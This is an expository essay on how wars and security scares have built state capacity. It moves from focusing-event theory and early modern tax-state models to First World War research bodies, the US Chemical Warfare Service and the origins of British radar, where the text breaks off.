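# How External Security Crises Have Shaped Government Capacity for Dangerous Technologies

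## Security crises, state capacity and coalitions

Governments have built much of their capacity to handle dangerous technologies during wars, or soon after attacks and scares. This capacity includes research agencies, weapons laboratories, inspectorates, vaccine stockpiles and laws that let officials restrict what private firms make or sell. Historians and political scientists have long studied how foreign threats change what a state can do. Public policy scholars have studied why some shocks lead to new laws and institutions when most do not.

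Crises differ widely in how much government capacity they build. The alarm of 1940 gave the United States a wartime research office that put new weapons into use before the war ended, while the anthrax letters of 2001 set off a biodefence effort with a far more mixed record. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, compared the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. The financial crisis strengthened existing regulators. The pandemic killed more than 7 million people by official counts but produced little or no lasting change in international arrangements against similar threats. WannaCry infected over 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain afterwards centralised its response to cyber crises, but international rules hardly changed because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.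 Only WannaCry came from a foreign adversary (a group linked to North Korea), so the comparison is a loose guide to the effects of wars and attacks.

### The terms

A security crisis is a war, attack or sudden perceived threat that leaders treat as urgent and as endangering the state. *Crises in World Politics* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 1982) gives the defeat of France in June 1940 as an example for Britain. The book's own definition is stricter, requiring decision makers to perceive a threat, time pressure and a likelihood of military hostilities. That would exclude a rival's satellite launch that alarms a government but does not lead it to expect fighting. Under both definitions, a crisis depends on what leaders believe, so two governments can disagree about whether the same dispute is a crisis. Brecher and Wilkenfeld count only Portugal as in crisis during its 1955 confrontation with India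 over Goa.

An external threat is danger from a foreign state or group, such as the Soviet threat to the United States during the Cold War. The term does not cover domestic conflict or domestic accidents like the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, using money, skilled staff, information and legal authority. Several nineteenth-century Latin American states had little of it beyond the major cities, according to work reviewed by vom Hau (2012) in *State capacity and inclusive development*. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, advise against measuring capacity by results, because a government that chose not to act would then look the same as one that could not.

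Capacity is also uneven inside a single government, which is why the sociologist Theda Skocpol wrote of "state capacities" in the plural. For dangerous technologies, an especially important division is between the capacity to develop a technology, which means inventing, building and fielding it, and the capacity to control one, which means inspecting it, restricting it and making it safe, even when it is the government's own. Development requires laboratories, engineers and a buyer, while control requires inspectors who understand the work about as well as the builders do and have the legal power to stop it. A frightened government has a much stronger reason to pay for a weapon than to pay for somebody who might delay it. The Soviet Union ran power reactors for decades before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Chatham House notes that governments agreed only after that accident to binding conventions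 on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked.

The split between a state's ability to build and its ability to regulate is easy to overstate. Hanson and Sigman estimated state capacity around the world from 1960 to 2015 and found that the abilities to tax, coerce and administer were strongly interrelated. On that evidence, a state that builds well should usually regulate well too. But their estimates describe whole states, and a state that is competent overall can still leave a particular office unstaffed.

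A narrow coalition is a governing alliance of a few groups, such as the executive, the military and selected firms or scientists. In the seventeenth-century Netherlands, the ruling families and merchants who paid for the country's wars formed a narrow coalition. A broad coalition must satisfy many groups, such as workers, firms, legislators and civilian experts. Malaysia came close to this after the Second World War, with an alliance of officials, business elites, the middle classes and communal leaders.

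Scholars disagree about which kind of coalition builds more state capacity. In vom Hau's account, the political scientist Dan Slater found that elites in Southeast Asia accepted higher taxes where an encompassing alliance wanted the state to protect it from popular revolt. David Waldner, who compared Syria, Turkey, South Korea and Taiwan, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that united elites built effective developmental states, while divided elites had to buy support from other classes, which lowered taxes and raised demands for payments. Part of the disagreement may be about terms, since Slater's encompassing alliance is still largely among the better-off, and vom Hau criticizes most such studies for not explaining how they distinguish elite unity from elite conflict. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher 2012) applies a more general theory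 to East Asia, in which the number of supporters a ruler cannot do without is a main explanation of policy. A ruler who needs only a few supporters can reward them privately, but one who needs many finds it cheaper to provide things everybody can use.

A policy window is a short period in which a shock makes otherwise blocked decisions possible. For example, the *Exxon Valdez* spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Lead time is the time between deciding to build a capacity and that capacity first affecting events. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new when WannaCry struck, but it could coordinate the response because most of its lead time had already passed.

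### Focusing events and policy windows

The idea of the window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book on agendas described policymaking as three streams. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) explains that one stream carries problems competing for attention, another proposed solutions, and the third political conditions such as the national mood and the balance of parties. The streams usually run separately. When a window opens, a policy entrepreneur (Kingdon's term for someone who spends time, energy and resources promoting a change) can tie a favoured solution to the problem of the moment.

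A solution often has to exist before the problem draws attention, because attention moves on before anyone can design one from scratch. A government that starts drafting its plan on the day of an attack is probably too late. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most policy windows close unused.

Kingdon called the push that draws attention a focusing event, which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland (2018) considers that too broad. His own 1997 definition covers events that are sudden, relatively rare, actually or potentially harmful, concentrated on a place or community, and known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. He calls them *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much force one will have, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) stress in *During Disaster*. If only the shocks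 that moved governments count as crises, then crises move governments by definition. With Birkland's criteria, researchers can also count the shocks that did not move governments.

Many crises do not lead to policy change. Research reviewed by DeLeo and colleagues suggests that single events seldom open policy windows, and that windows open more often after repeated experience of the same problem. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but rarely change the law, partly because rival groups promote their own versions of the problem. The attacks of September 2001, by contrast, led to large changes in aviation security worldwide. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, traced such differences to the event itself and to the make-up of the policy community around it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) cites "policy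 monopolies" to explain why some fields change little for long periods. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used this term for arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions deciding it.

A new law does not prove that a government has learned from a crisis. Between March and the third quarter of 2020, the US Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19, including an $8.3 billion health package and about $2 trillion in economic relief. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws dealt with the immediate damage but did not rebuild institutions to prevent another pandemic. Their data end less than a year into the pandemic, so the finding is preliminary, but the distinction between spending money and rebuilding institutions also applies to wars.

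Security crises don't fully fit Birkland's definition, because officials often learn of a foreign danger well before the public does. That may favour narrow coalitions, because a president, a few generals and a few scientists can act on a secret report, whereas a broad coalition usually needs a reason it can discuss openly.

### From threat to usable output

The claim under test is a causal chain:

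threat → shared perception → coalition → authority and money → staff → usable output

An external threat can lead a government to build new capacity through a series of steps, any of which can fail even if the earlier ones succeeded. First, leaders and the groups they depend on come to see the threat in roughly the same way, and they form a coalition or rearrange an existing one. The coalition then grants legal powers and a budget that pays for skilled people. Those people produce something that works in time to be useful, such as a weapon, a warning system, a vaccine or an inspection regime.

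Evidence from the United States is mixed on whether external threats help build political coalitions, though many commentators assume that a common enemy unites a country. Myrick, in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), tested that assumption in three ways. In congressional speeches, crises once coincided with less partisan language about the adversary, but many recent crises have coincided with more. In Gallup polls, heightened threat narrowed the partisan gap in presidential approval, but the effect soon faded. Myrick then showed 2,500 American adults intelligence reports about threats from China. Attitudes toward China converged when the information came from nonpartisan experts, but moved further apart when a partisan cue accompanied the same information. Yeung and Xu, in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, later found no measurable change in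 hostility between the parties' supporters, which is evidence against both the hope that threats unite them and the fear that threats make the hostility worse. These studies mostly measure speech and opinion, and legislators who dislike each other can still vote for the same budget, so the findings weaken the claim that threats produce coalitions but don't refute it.

Members of a coalition may also agree about the danger but resist the remedy. People who lose out from new technology use politics to slow it down. The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor therefore expects faster innovation where external threats outweigh domestic tensions, a condition called "creative insecurity" in Taylor's book, according to a Georgia Tech notice. Chatham House observes that authority tends to concentrate temporarily in a crisis, which lets officials bypass the usual vetoes, but only while others accept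 their right to decide. Where people contest that right, the response fragments or stalls.

Money does not automatically produce competent staff. Vom Hau concludes from research on Latin America and other late-developing regions that wars do not build states where there are no state institutions to begin with. Many scholars attribute a working bureaucracy to merit-based hiring, predictable careers and a shared sense of purpose, which take years to establish. Officials also need close ties to firms without falling under their control. Similarly, Chatham House concludes from its modern cases that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. If this also holds for security crises, much of the credit historians give to wars belongs to the people who built those mechanisms beforehand.

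Capacity also depends on output, which expertise does not guarantee. When the WannaCry attack hit, the British government had an expert cyber agency, but some hospital trusts still shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread the same evening by buying a domain name.

### Problems of evidence

Historians have written far more about agencies that worked than about those that failed, and less still about scares that led to no new agency. Choosing cases by their outcome distorts conclusions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases picked without regard to outcome, and all three conclusions changed. Similarly, ten effective agencies born in crises are weak evidence that crises build capacity if there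 were two hundred crises, or if just as many good agencies appeared in quiet years.

Threat and capacity may also be connected in other ways. Gennaioli and Voth point out in *State Capacity* that a strong state can be a cause of war instead of its consequence, because rulers choose many of their wars and consider their own strength when they do. Wealth or a large scientific establishment might make a country both a more attractive rival and better at building agencies. Other changes also coincide with changes in threat. Myrick notes that the Soviet threat vanished just as southern states were realigning with the Republican Party and Congress was changing its rules. Comparing the Cold War with the years after it cannot separate the effects of these changes.

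Finally, no one can observe how a state would have developed without its crisis, so historians have to infer from substitutes what the United States would have been like without the 1941 attack, for example. Schenoni's *Bringing War Back in* offers one of the better substitutes by comparing states that won and lost Latin American wars between 1865 and 1913. Its difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in capacity among the winners from the change among the losers, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. The method assumes that winners and losers would otherwise have developed in parallel, which is debatable because stronger states tend to win. Since every state in the comparison fought, the method can estimate the effect of losing rather than winning, but not the effect of fighting a war at all.

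### What would count against the thesis

The claim that security crises build capacity has to be read as probabilistic, so one failed agency would not refute it. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, reads Skocpol's theory of revolutions, one of the arguments Geddes retested, in the same way. If the theory is that foreign threat makes revolution more likely, without always producing one, Geddes's own data support it. Sekhon still accepts Geddes's objection to how Skocpol chose the cases. A probabilistic reading makes the claim about crises harder to refute, though not impossible.

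The claim that security crises build state capacity would be seriously weakened if threatened states gained effective agencies no more often than unthreatened states of similar wealth and prior competence. Dated records could also weaken it by showing that an agency's budget, staff and plans were already growing before the crisis and kept growing at the same pace afterward. In that case, the crisis did little to cause the growth. An agency that delivered its first useful product after the danger had passed would not contradict the causal claim, but it would weaken the idea that governments can wait for a crisis and then catch up.

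Whether a crisis has to be external to build state capacity needs a separate test. If domestic accidents produce inspectorates as good as those that follow foreign attacks, then foreign danger is not what builds capacity, at least the capacity to control dangerous technologies. The *Exxon Valdez* spill and the Chernobyl disaster already suggest this.

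## War and the growth of the tax state, 1500 to 1914

The longest record of foreign danger building state capacity comes from taxation. In 1500 the English crown collected about 1.5 days' urban wages per inhabitant each year, and by 1780 it collected more than 15. Over the same period, Ottoman revenue fell from 1.7 days' wages to 1.5. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) gives these figures and also reports that a great-power war was under way in about 95% of the years between 1500 and 1700. The Ottomans fought in many of these wars, so any account that credits war with the rise of the tax state has to explain why it had this effect in England and not in the Ottoman Empire.

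### Tilly's mechanism

The best-known explanation comes from the American sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war". *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) compares European rulers to racketeers selling protection, though with the advantage of legitimacy. *The State as Organized Crime* (Labaree, 2021) stresses that the people who turned feudal kingdoms into states wanted to fight effectively against close competitors and did not plan the centralised institutions that resulted.

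A ruler with armed neighbours has to match their forces, and after about 1500 that became far more expensive. Cannon could bring down a fortress within hours that had once held out for a year, so Italian engineers designed brick-faced earthen bulwarks that withstood cannon fire but cost immense sums. Firearms also required training, so rulers began to keep soldiers in garrison and drill them continuously. Austria's army grew from about 9,000 men in 1550 to 253,000 in 1780. According to Gennaioli and Voth, military costs regularly took 80% or more of government spending.

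Medieval kings had lived largely off their own estates, which could not pay for a standing army. Rulers therefore turned to taxes, and had to find out who owned what and make them pay. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) describes this part of Tilly's argument as a shift from indirect to direct rule. Under indirect rule, a king let local lords defend their districts and collect revenue there, because bad roads left little choice. Direct rule gave that job of collecting revenue to the king's own officials. Prussia made this change in Silesia after seizing it from Austria in 1740. It replaced tax farmers (contractors who bought the right to collect taxes) with salaried officials, suppressed the assembly that had represented regional interests, and more than doubled yearly revenue.

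People resisted heavier taxes, and putting down every revolt was expensive, so rulers bargained. They gave assemblies a say over new taxes or confirmed legal rights, and got steadier payment in return. In Tilly's account, the bargains and the officials outlasted the war and made the next one easier to pay for. States that failed to keep up lost territory or disappeared. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. The process was slow, and even in France indirect rule prevailed until the Revolution of 1789.

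### Why a likely war might raise taxes for good

*State Capacity, Conflict and Development* (Besley and Persson, 2009) turns part of this argument into a mathematical model of a country with two groups of equal size and two periods. One group governs first and may lose office before the second period. The tax system it inherits sets a ceiling on tax rates, because people can earn part of their income out of the collectors' sight. Besley and Persson call this ceiling fiscal capacity. The government can raise it for the second period by paying for auditors and record-keeping in the first. Whoever governs in the second period can spend the revenue on defence, which benefits both groups equally, or give it to their own supporters.

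The assumption that defence serves everyone does most of the work. A group that may soon be out of office has reason to hesitate over a better tax system, since its opponents could use it against the very people who built it. If war is likely, that worry fades, because either group would spend the money on defence. The expected future value of a unit of public money to the governing group is

E(λ) = φα + (1 − φ) × 2[1 − θ − γ(1 − 2θ)]

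Here φ is the chance of an external threat, α is the value of a unit of defence spending if the threat appears, and γ is the chance that the group loses office. The weight θ, between 0 and ½, measures how far political institutions make a government care about its opponents' welfare. A unit of money left in private hands is worth 1. The government keeps improving the tax system up to the point where

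w × [E(λ) − 1] = λ₁ × F′

The left side is taxable income, w, multiplied by the extra value of money in public rather than private hands. On the right, F′ is the cost of raising the ceiling slightly, and λ₁ is the value of public money today. If E(λ) is less than 1, the government leaves the tax system as it is.

A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose the governing group has an even chance of losing office and gives its opponents' welfare a third of the weight it gives its own. It then expects to lose about as much from peacetime handouts as it gains, and the second half of the formula for E(λ) is exactly 1 − φ. If defence money is worth 3 under threat, the extra value of public money is 2φ. The example also assumes that the marginal cost of raising the ceiling increases linearly, at a rate that leads a peacetime government facing a 20% chance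 of threat to add two percentage points.

| Chance of external threat in the next period | Extra value of public money | Points added to the tax ceiling, if at peace now | Points added, if at war now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 8 | 4 |

The government facing an 80% chance of threat invests four times as much as the one facing a 20% chance. The gap would be wider in the full model, where governments also invest in courts, which raise incomes and therefore the revenue from any tax.

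In the last column, a war already under way halves the investment in this example, because soldiers and auditors are paid from the same budget. Besley and Persson (2009), in *The Origins of State Capacity*, derive the general result that expecting to need defence later raises investment in the state, while needing it now lowers investment. Yet Britain introduced its income tax in the budget of 1798, five years into its war with revolutionary France. The model treats the danger in one year and the next as independent, whereas a long war is usually a sign of more war to come.

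*Wars and state capacity* (Besley and Persson 2008) makes the opposite prediction for civil war, that it lowers investment in taxation compared with a society free of conflict. In the paper's model, groups take up arms only when the winner can hand out the state's revenue to its own side. A government that could lose power to rebels has less reason to build a tax system that its successors would inherit. It also has less reason to invest in prosperity, because higher wages would make its soldiers more expensive. The United States does not fit the prediction about civil war easily, since it first adopted an income tax in 1861, during its Civil War. This may be because the Union government could treat the Confederacy much as it would have treated a foreign enemy.

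### When money decides wars

Gennaioli and Voth doubt that early modern war served a common interest, because it was often the "sport of kings", fought for a prince's glory. They also note that medieval Europe and precolonial Bali had frequent wars without developing highly capable, centralised states. In their explanation, whether war built such states depended on how far money could buy victory.

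In their model, two rulers each decide how many districts to bring under central tax collection. To do so a ruler must buy off or defeat the local lords who would lose their revenue, starting with the least hostile, so each further district costs more. If war comes, it uses up one period's revenue, and in the next period the winner takes the revenue of both countries. Raising more revenue improves a ruler's odds of winning but also makes the country a richer prize. When the two countries are identical, each ruler's revenue is

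R = (1/c) × [1 + (p/4)(m − 3)]

where c reflects the cost of overcoming domestic opposition, p is the probability of war and m measures how strongly money affects the outcome. In permanent peace each ruler would collect 1/c. If war is certain and m equals 1, each collects half of that. Neither ruler wants to pay for a tax system that a poorer neighbour has a good chance of capturing.

Gennaioli and Voth can guarantee a single equilibrium, in which neither ruler would gain by changing course alone, when m, the importance of money in war, is 1 or less. For higher values there may be none or several, so they use a simpler formula for the odds of victory. Under that formula, the threat of war leads rulers to build state capacity once money matters enough, and this threshold is higher for a divided country than for a cohesive one. Between the two thresholds, the same threat leads the cohesive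 country's ruler to build and the divided country's ruler to hold back. If the divided country is also much less effective on the battlefield, its ruler collects less revenue as money becomes more important. Poland's history resembles this. Its assembly of nobles could pass reforms only unanimously. Its revenue was half of England's in 1500 and 5% by 1780, and its neighbours eventually divided up the whole country.

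To test the model, Gennaioli and Voth collected data on 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the side with more revenue won less than half the time. After that it usually won, and it won more often when its revenue advantage was larger. Over the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the revenue gap raised the richer side's chance of winning from 54.5% to 62.8%. The evidence for a turning point around 1650 is thin, because only 38 of the battles in their statistical comparison came before that date and the estimate for the later period is significant only at the 10% level.

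They then divided states into cohesive and fragmented ones, based on the number of earlier states on the same territory, its area and its ethnic mix. After 1650, taxation relative to wages fell in a third of the half-century periods for fragmented states and an eighth for cohesive ones. Before 1650, it fell in an eighth of the periods for fragmented states and none for cohesive ones. On average, fragmented states also collected more when money mattered more in battle, but their response was about 40% as strong as that of cohesive states. "Dropping out" therefore describes Poland better than it describes fragmented states as a group. The comparison has only 53 observations.

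Strong states may also have chosen to fight more often, so Gennaioli and Voth used wars among a country's neighbours as a stand-in for danger its ruler had not chosen. This raised the estimated effect of constant war, compared with none, from 5.5 to 17.2 days' wages in yearly tax per head. The higher figure is more than twice the average tax burden in their data. Neighbours' wars predicted a country's own wars only weakly in this sample, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

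### Evidence from tax systems and borders

Besley and Persson compared the modern tax systems of 103 countries with the share of years each had spent in external wars between 1816 (or independence, if later) and 1975. Countries that had spent a larger share of those years at war taxed more, and relied more on income taxes and less on customs duties. An extra ten years of war per century was associated with a score about 0.06 higher on the study's measure of total taxation, which runs from 0 to 1. The average country had been at war for about three years per century. These comparisons control for each country's history of democracy and the origin of its legal system.

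Besley and Persson do not claim that war caused the difference. Some of the correlations weaken when they compare countries only within the same region, which means that much of the pattern reflects the contrast between Western Europe and places such as Africa. Income per head is correlated with past war in much the same way as taxation, which suggests that a history of war may accompany whatever made some countries rich. The sample also leaves out states that war destroyed.

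Scott Abramson, a political scientist, mapped European states from 1100 to 1790 and concluded that trade and economic conditions shaped them more than war did. Cederman and colleagues matched his maps from 1490 onward with a list of 346 wars between states. They found that Europe's territory became much more concentrated. The chance that two randomly chosen points lay in the same state rose from 9% in 1490 to 23% in 1790.

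Cederman and colleagues then examined every pair of states in five-year steps, for 3.3 million observations in total. A state took more land from an opponent in war than from a country it was at peace with. The estimated difference was 1.16 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly a tripling, but the ratio is only a rough guide because most pairs exchanged no land in a given five years. Larger states gained the most from war. States that had already conquered a lot went on to conquer more, even when each pair was compared only with itself over time.

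States gained territory peacefully as well as by conquest. Conquest accounted for most of Prussia's growth after the mid-seventeenth century, but France gained slightly more land peacefully than by war between 1490 and the Revolution, and the Habsburgs owed much of their early expansion to marriages. Small states were more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime, but in peacetime large states were more likely to disappear, for reasons such as dynastic unions.

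This is good evidence that war enlarged the states that survived, but weaker evidence about their competence, because larger states did not always have more capacity. The Habsburg and Russian empires expanded more than France did, yet both were slow to introduce direct rule. Cederman and colleagues also doubt that any statistical method could isolate the effect of war in a process where conquest makes further war more likely.

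### Paying for war without taxing

Latin America is the standard counterexample. The sociologist Miguel Angel Centeno argued in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that the region's wars mostly left debts instead of strong states. The wars were few and usually limited, and governments paid for them with foreign loans, customs duties and printed money. Governments had almost no officials who could collect a tax on land or income, and elites often feared the poor at home more than a neighbour's army. Schenoni's comparison complicates this picture because the states that lost wars fell behind those that won. However, it cannot measure the effect of fighting itself.

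Centeno's point about loans applies well beyond Latin America. The political scientist Didac Queralt published a 2019 study of how governments around the world had paid for their wars since 1816. A government that pays for war with taxes has to assess people's wealth and check that they pay, and it often has to share power with them in return. A government that borrows abroad can put this off. If it later defaults, its creditors may write off part of the debt or accept something other than tax revenue, and the government never develops the tax system it would otherwise have needed.

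The governments that borrowed might have been weaker from the start, so Queralt used financial panics that suddenly cut off international lending to almost everyone. Countries that fought while lending was cut off developed greater fiscal capacity in the long run than countries that fought while credit was available. Britain also borrowed heavily for its wars, but it had the tax revenue to service its debts. By 1803–12 its taxes had reached about 36% of national income, according to figures that Besley and Persson cite.

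Plunder, like foreign loans, could spare rulers from raising taxes. Cederman and colleagues note that Sweden extracted so much from conquered German territory during the Thirty Years' War that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home. Frederick the Great of Prussia took enough from Saxony, Mecklenburg and Pomerania to cover between a third and a half of the cost of the Seven Years' War. Tilly's argument that costly armies lead to taxation therefore depends on rulers having no easier source of money. The theory of systemic vulnerability, developed for later East Asian states, includes scarce resources alongside foreign threat for the same reason.

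Besley and Persson's assumption that foreign danger unites a country is also open to doubt. A regional lord may expect better treatment from the invader than from the king. *External threats political turnover and fiscal capacity* presents a model in which domestic groups do not always share an interest in resisting a foreign enemy, and war between states can lead to civil war. In the model, greater external risk makes civil war less likely only under certain conditions. Taylor's concept of creative insecurity avoids this difficulty because, by definition, it covers only cases where external threats outweigh domestic tensions. Cederman and colleagues also cite research on Africa that links past warfare to states with both high fiscal capacity and a lot of internal conflict, a combination that should be rare if external war simply built common interests.

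### From tax offices to technical agencies

Tax collection involved technical work. After 1713, excises and other indirect taxes on home-produced goods and services brought in more than three quarters of British tax revenue. Excise officers had to visit breweries and distilleries, measure the vats and calculate what the owner owed. This required trained inspectors with a legal right to enter private premises, and governments need much the same to control a dangerous technology. They also need reliable revenue to fund research agencies and weapons laboratories.

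Excise officers, however, brought in money, which safety inspectors usually do not. A government at war therefore had reason to hire more excise officers even if nobody in it cared about regulation. Besley and Persson's results hint that this difference matters. A history of external war had almost no relationship with the strength of modern rules protecting investors from a company's own directors (a coefficient of 0.029, compared with 0.555 for total taxation), though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. A long history of parliamentary democracy did go with stronger protection, which fits the idea that broad coalitions do more than wars to build the capacity to restrain powerful firms.

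Tax revenue is also easier to judge than research. Officials could count it every year and replace a collector who brought in too little, whereas a laboratory can spend its budget competently for years without producing a usable weapon. The tax state grew slowly, and Gennaioli and Voth measured its progress in half-centuries. Those intervals are too long to show whether a government alarmed at the start of a war can have a working laboratory before it ends.

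## Research bodies of the First World War and British radar, 1914 to 1940

Governments hurriedly founded several research bodies during the First World War, and most of them contributed more to the Second. In August 1916, seven months before the United States entered the first war, Congress voted $1 million for a naval research laboratory, but construction had not begun when that war ended. The navy's civilian advisers could not agree on a site, according to Scott's *Naval Consulting Board of the United States* (1920). Thomas Edison wanted Sandy Hook, outside New York Harbor, while a majority of the site committee preferred Annapolis. The U.S. Navy dates the laboratory to 2 July 1923.

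### Advisers without authority

The American effort began with aircraft, when Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) on 3 March 1915. According to NASA, which absorbed NACA in 1958, Congress did so because America lagged behind other powers in aviation. The plan predated the war. SpaceNews traces NACA's design to a British committee of 1909, and Charles Walcott of the Smithsonian Institution set up a forerunner in 1913, according to *World War I and the Creation of the National Research Council* (National Academies Press).

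According to Defense Media Network, NACA's twelve members could "supervise and direct" the scientific study of flight, but they were unpaid and had only $5,000 a year to spend. President Woodrow Wilson feared that a national aviation laboratory would breach American neutrality and authorised one only in 1917, according to Vice's *NACA the forerunner to NASA turns 100*. The laboratory had no working wind tunnel until 1920. NACA's wartime contribution was mostly organisational. NASA credits it with calling the first joint meeting of aircraft makers and government agencies, which helped create an industry association and led to a board for aircraft production. American pilots in France still flew mainly French and British aircraft.

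The Naval Consulting Board was a response to a German submarine's sinking of the liner *Lusitania* on 7 May 1915. Two months later the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Edison to lead a group of civilian experts. The board first met on 7 October. Eleven engineering and scientific societies chose most of its 24 members, who at first paid their own travel costs. Congress gave the board $25,000 for expenses in August 1916, but no power over the navy's bureaus. According to Scott, the law fixed each bureau's duties and its budget a year ahead, down to the number of scrubwomen. The bureau chiefs advised against putting naval officers on the board's committees.

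The board invited ideas from the public and, together with the navy, received about 110,000. Examiners sent roughly 110 to committees, and one, a device for testing and training would-be pilots, went into production. Many people proposed hanging nets or steel plates around ships without considering how much these would slow them down. Examiners learned to expect a wave of these letters after every widely reported sinking. France did better, with about 2% of one batch of 35,313 proposals reaching its technical bureaus, but it had facilities for experiments and long experience of making arms. Outsiders in America knew only what the censored newspapers printed. Edison had better access, but the navy accepted none of his 45 or so inventions, according to Monmouth Timeline's *Thomas Edison a man who will not be thwarted*.

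The board had more success with a problem it chose itself, hearing submerged submarines. A listening station at Nahant, Massachusetts, was ready on 7 April 1917, the day after the United States declared war, with engineers from General Electric and other firms. William Coolidge of General Electric found that a plain rubber tube, tied shut at one end, picked up underwater sound better than the specialised sensors he had attached to it. His "C tube" used two such receivers, one for each of the operator's ears. The operator turned the device until the sound seemed to come from straight ahead, which gave the submarine's direction to within about five degrees. It worked in Boston Harbor that August, and manufacturers built about 1,020. Ships had to stop to listen with it.

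Hagmann (2017) calls the public appeal a failed experiment in crowdsourcing and notes that the board deliberately avoided universities. The National Research Council did involve them. The astronomer George Ellery Hale persuaded the National Academy of Sciences to offer its help after a German submarine torpedoed the ferry *Sussex* in the spring of 1916, and Wilson approved the council that July. Hale (1918) recalled in *War Activities of the National Research Council* that the council started "essentially without funds" and that a private engineering foundation provided its office and first income. The council's income for the whole war was $347,550.

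The council could coordinate research but could not order anyone to do it. It gained influence by putting scientists inside the military. In July 1917, the army's Signal Corps asked for help in setting up a research division and made the physicist Robert Millikan an officer to run it. Allied scientists, including Ernest Rutherford, had arrived that spring with their own results, which spared the Americans much early work. A council team at New London, Connecticut, developed listening gear that could detect a vessel between one and ten miles away. In France, two American physicists led a service that located enemy guns by comparing when the sound of a shot reached several microphones.

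Much other work came too late. Echo-ranging, which finds a silent submarine by bouncing sound off it, was never used in combat. The New London device was perfected only after convoys had begun to reduce shipping losses, and the government's large nitrate plants for explosives were still unfinished at the armistice. Hagmann concludes that physics did not change the course of the war, which seems right for the American work.

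Britain's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research had a firmer place in government. An order of 28 July 1915, held in papers at the National Library of New Zealand, first established it as a committee of ministers with a scientific advisory council. Parliament voted £25,000 for the first year and £40,000 for the second, according to a 1917 report in the same library. In December 1916 a full department with its own parliamentary budget took over the committee's work. The National Archives records a £1 million fund to help firms set up joint research associations.

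The department's aims were largely industrial, and its early grants, to recipients such as Sheffield University and the Silk Association, could have had little effect at the front by 1918. State support for British science also predated the war. *War of words* (1999) shows that funding had been rising since the turn of the century, though it still treats the new department as a turning point. The department's greatest military value came in 1935, when its radio researchers carried out the first British radar test.

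### Poison gas and the service that outlived the war

Chemists got results to the front much faster than physicists did because industry already made the chemicals they needed. Germany had the world's leading dye industry, which could supply chlorine in bulk. Fritz Haber, who directed a state-backed chemistry institute in Berlin, redirected it to gas research and supervised the first large chlorine attack, near Ypres on 22 April 1915. Britain formed special engineer companies, recruited men with chemical training, and released chlorine at Loos five months later, on 25 September. Britain opened a permanent experimental ground at Porton in 1916.

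Mustard gas was harder to copy and took longer. German troops introduced it in July 1917, and British forces first used British-made mustard gas in September 1918. Protection developed faster than retaliation. Both sides issued better masks as new gases appeared, so gas caused many casualties without producing the breakthrough its advocates had expected. It accounted for more than a quarter of American battle casualties but far fewer deaths than other weapons.

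The United States began its research on gas warfare in April 1917 with a National Research Council committee on noxious gases. Most of the early work went to the Bureau of Mines, a civilian agency that Congress had created in 1910 after a series of mining disasters. Its staff already understood poisonous air and breathing equipment. The army therefore relied on expertise developed in response to domestic accidents, which suggests that foreign threats alone do not explain the government's capacity in this field.

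The bureau set up a laboratory at American University in Washington. The army formed a separate Gas Service in France on 3 September 1917, according to Heller. In mid-1918 it combined research, production and field units in the Chemical Warfare Service. Fandom's wiki page *United States Army Chemical Corps* lists 1,654 officers and 18,027 enlisted personnel in the new service by 1 November. The country had gone from a committee to an organisation of nearly 20,000 people in nineteen months, though American soldiers had first gone to the front line with British and French masks.

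The US Chemical Warfare Service survived demobilisation, and the National Defense Act of 1920 made it permanent. Most Americans wanted to give up chemical weapons, as did the army's chief of staff, Peyton March, who called gas warfare "savage" and "barbarous" in memoirs that Faith (2010) quotes. But General Amos Fries lobbied ably for the service. *U.S. Chemical Warfare Service* describes how he wrote articles, gave speeches and enlisted the chemical industry and the American Chemical Society. According to Army Chemical Review, supporters told Congress that other countries would keep chemical weapons and that any other army branch would neglect them.

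Fries kept up the campaign in *The Future of Chemical Warfare* (Fries and West, 1921). In 1926 the service and its industrial allies helped stop the Senate from approving the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. Historians use the term ratchet effect for the claim that government powers expand in a crisis and shrink only partly afterwards. The Chemical Warfare Service fits that description, but a narrow coalition of officers, chemists and manufacturers had to fight for its survival. The coalition then used its position to resist international control of chemical weapons.

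### A committee for a war that had not started

British radar began in 1934, when A. P. Rowe, a civil servant in the Air Ministry's research directorate, read through its files on air defence and found very little real science. He warned the director, H. E. Wimperis, that without some new scientific help Britain would probably lose any war that began within ten years. Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* reports that Wimperis had a committee under way within five months. No attack had prompted the committee, and Germany did not publicly admit to having an air force until March 1935.

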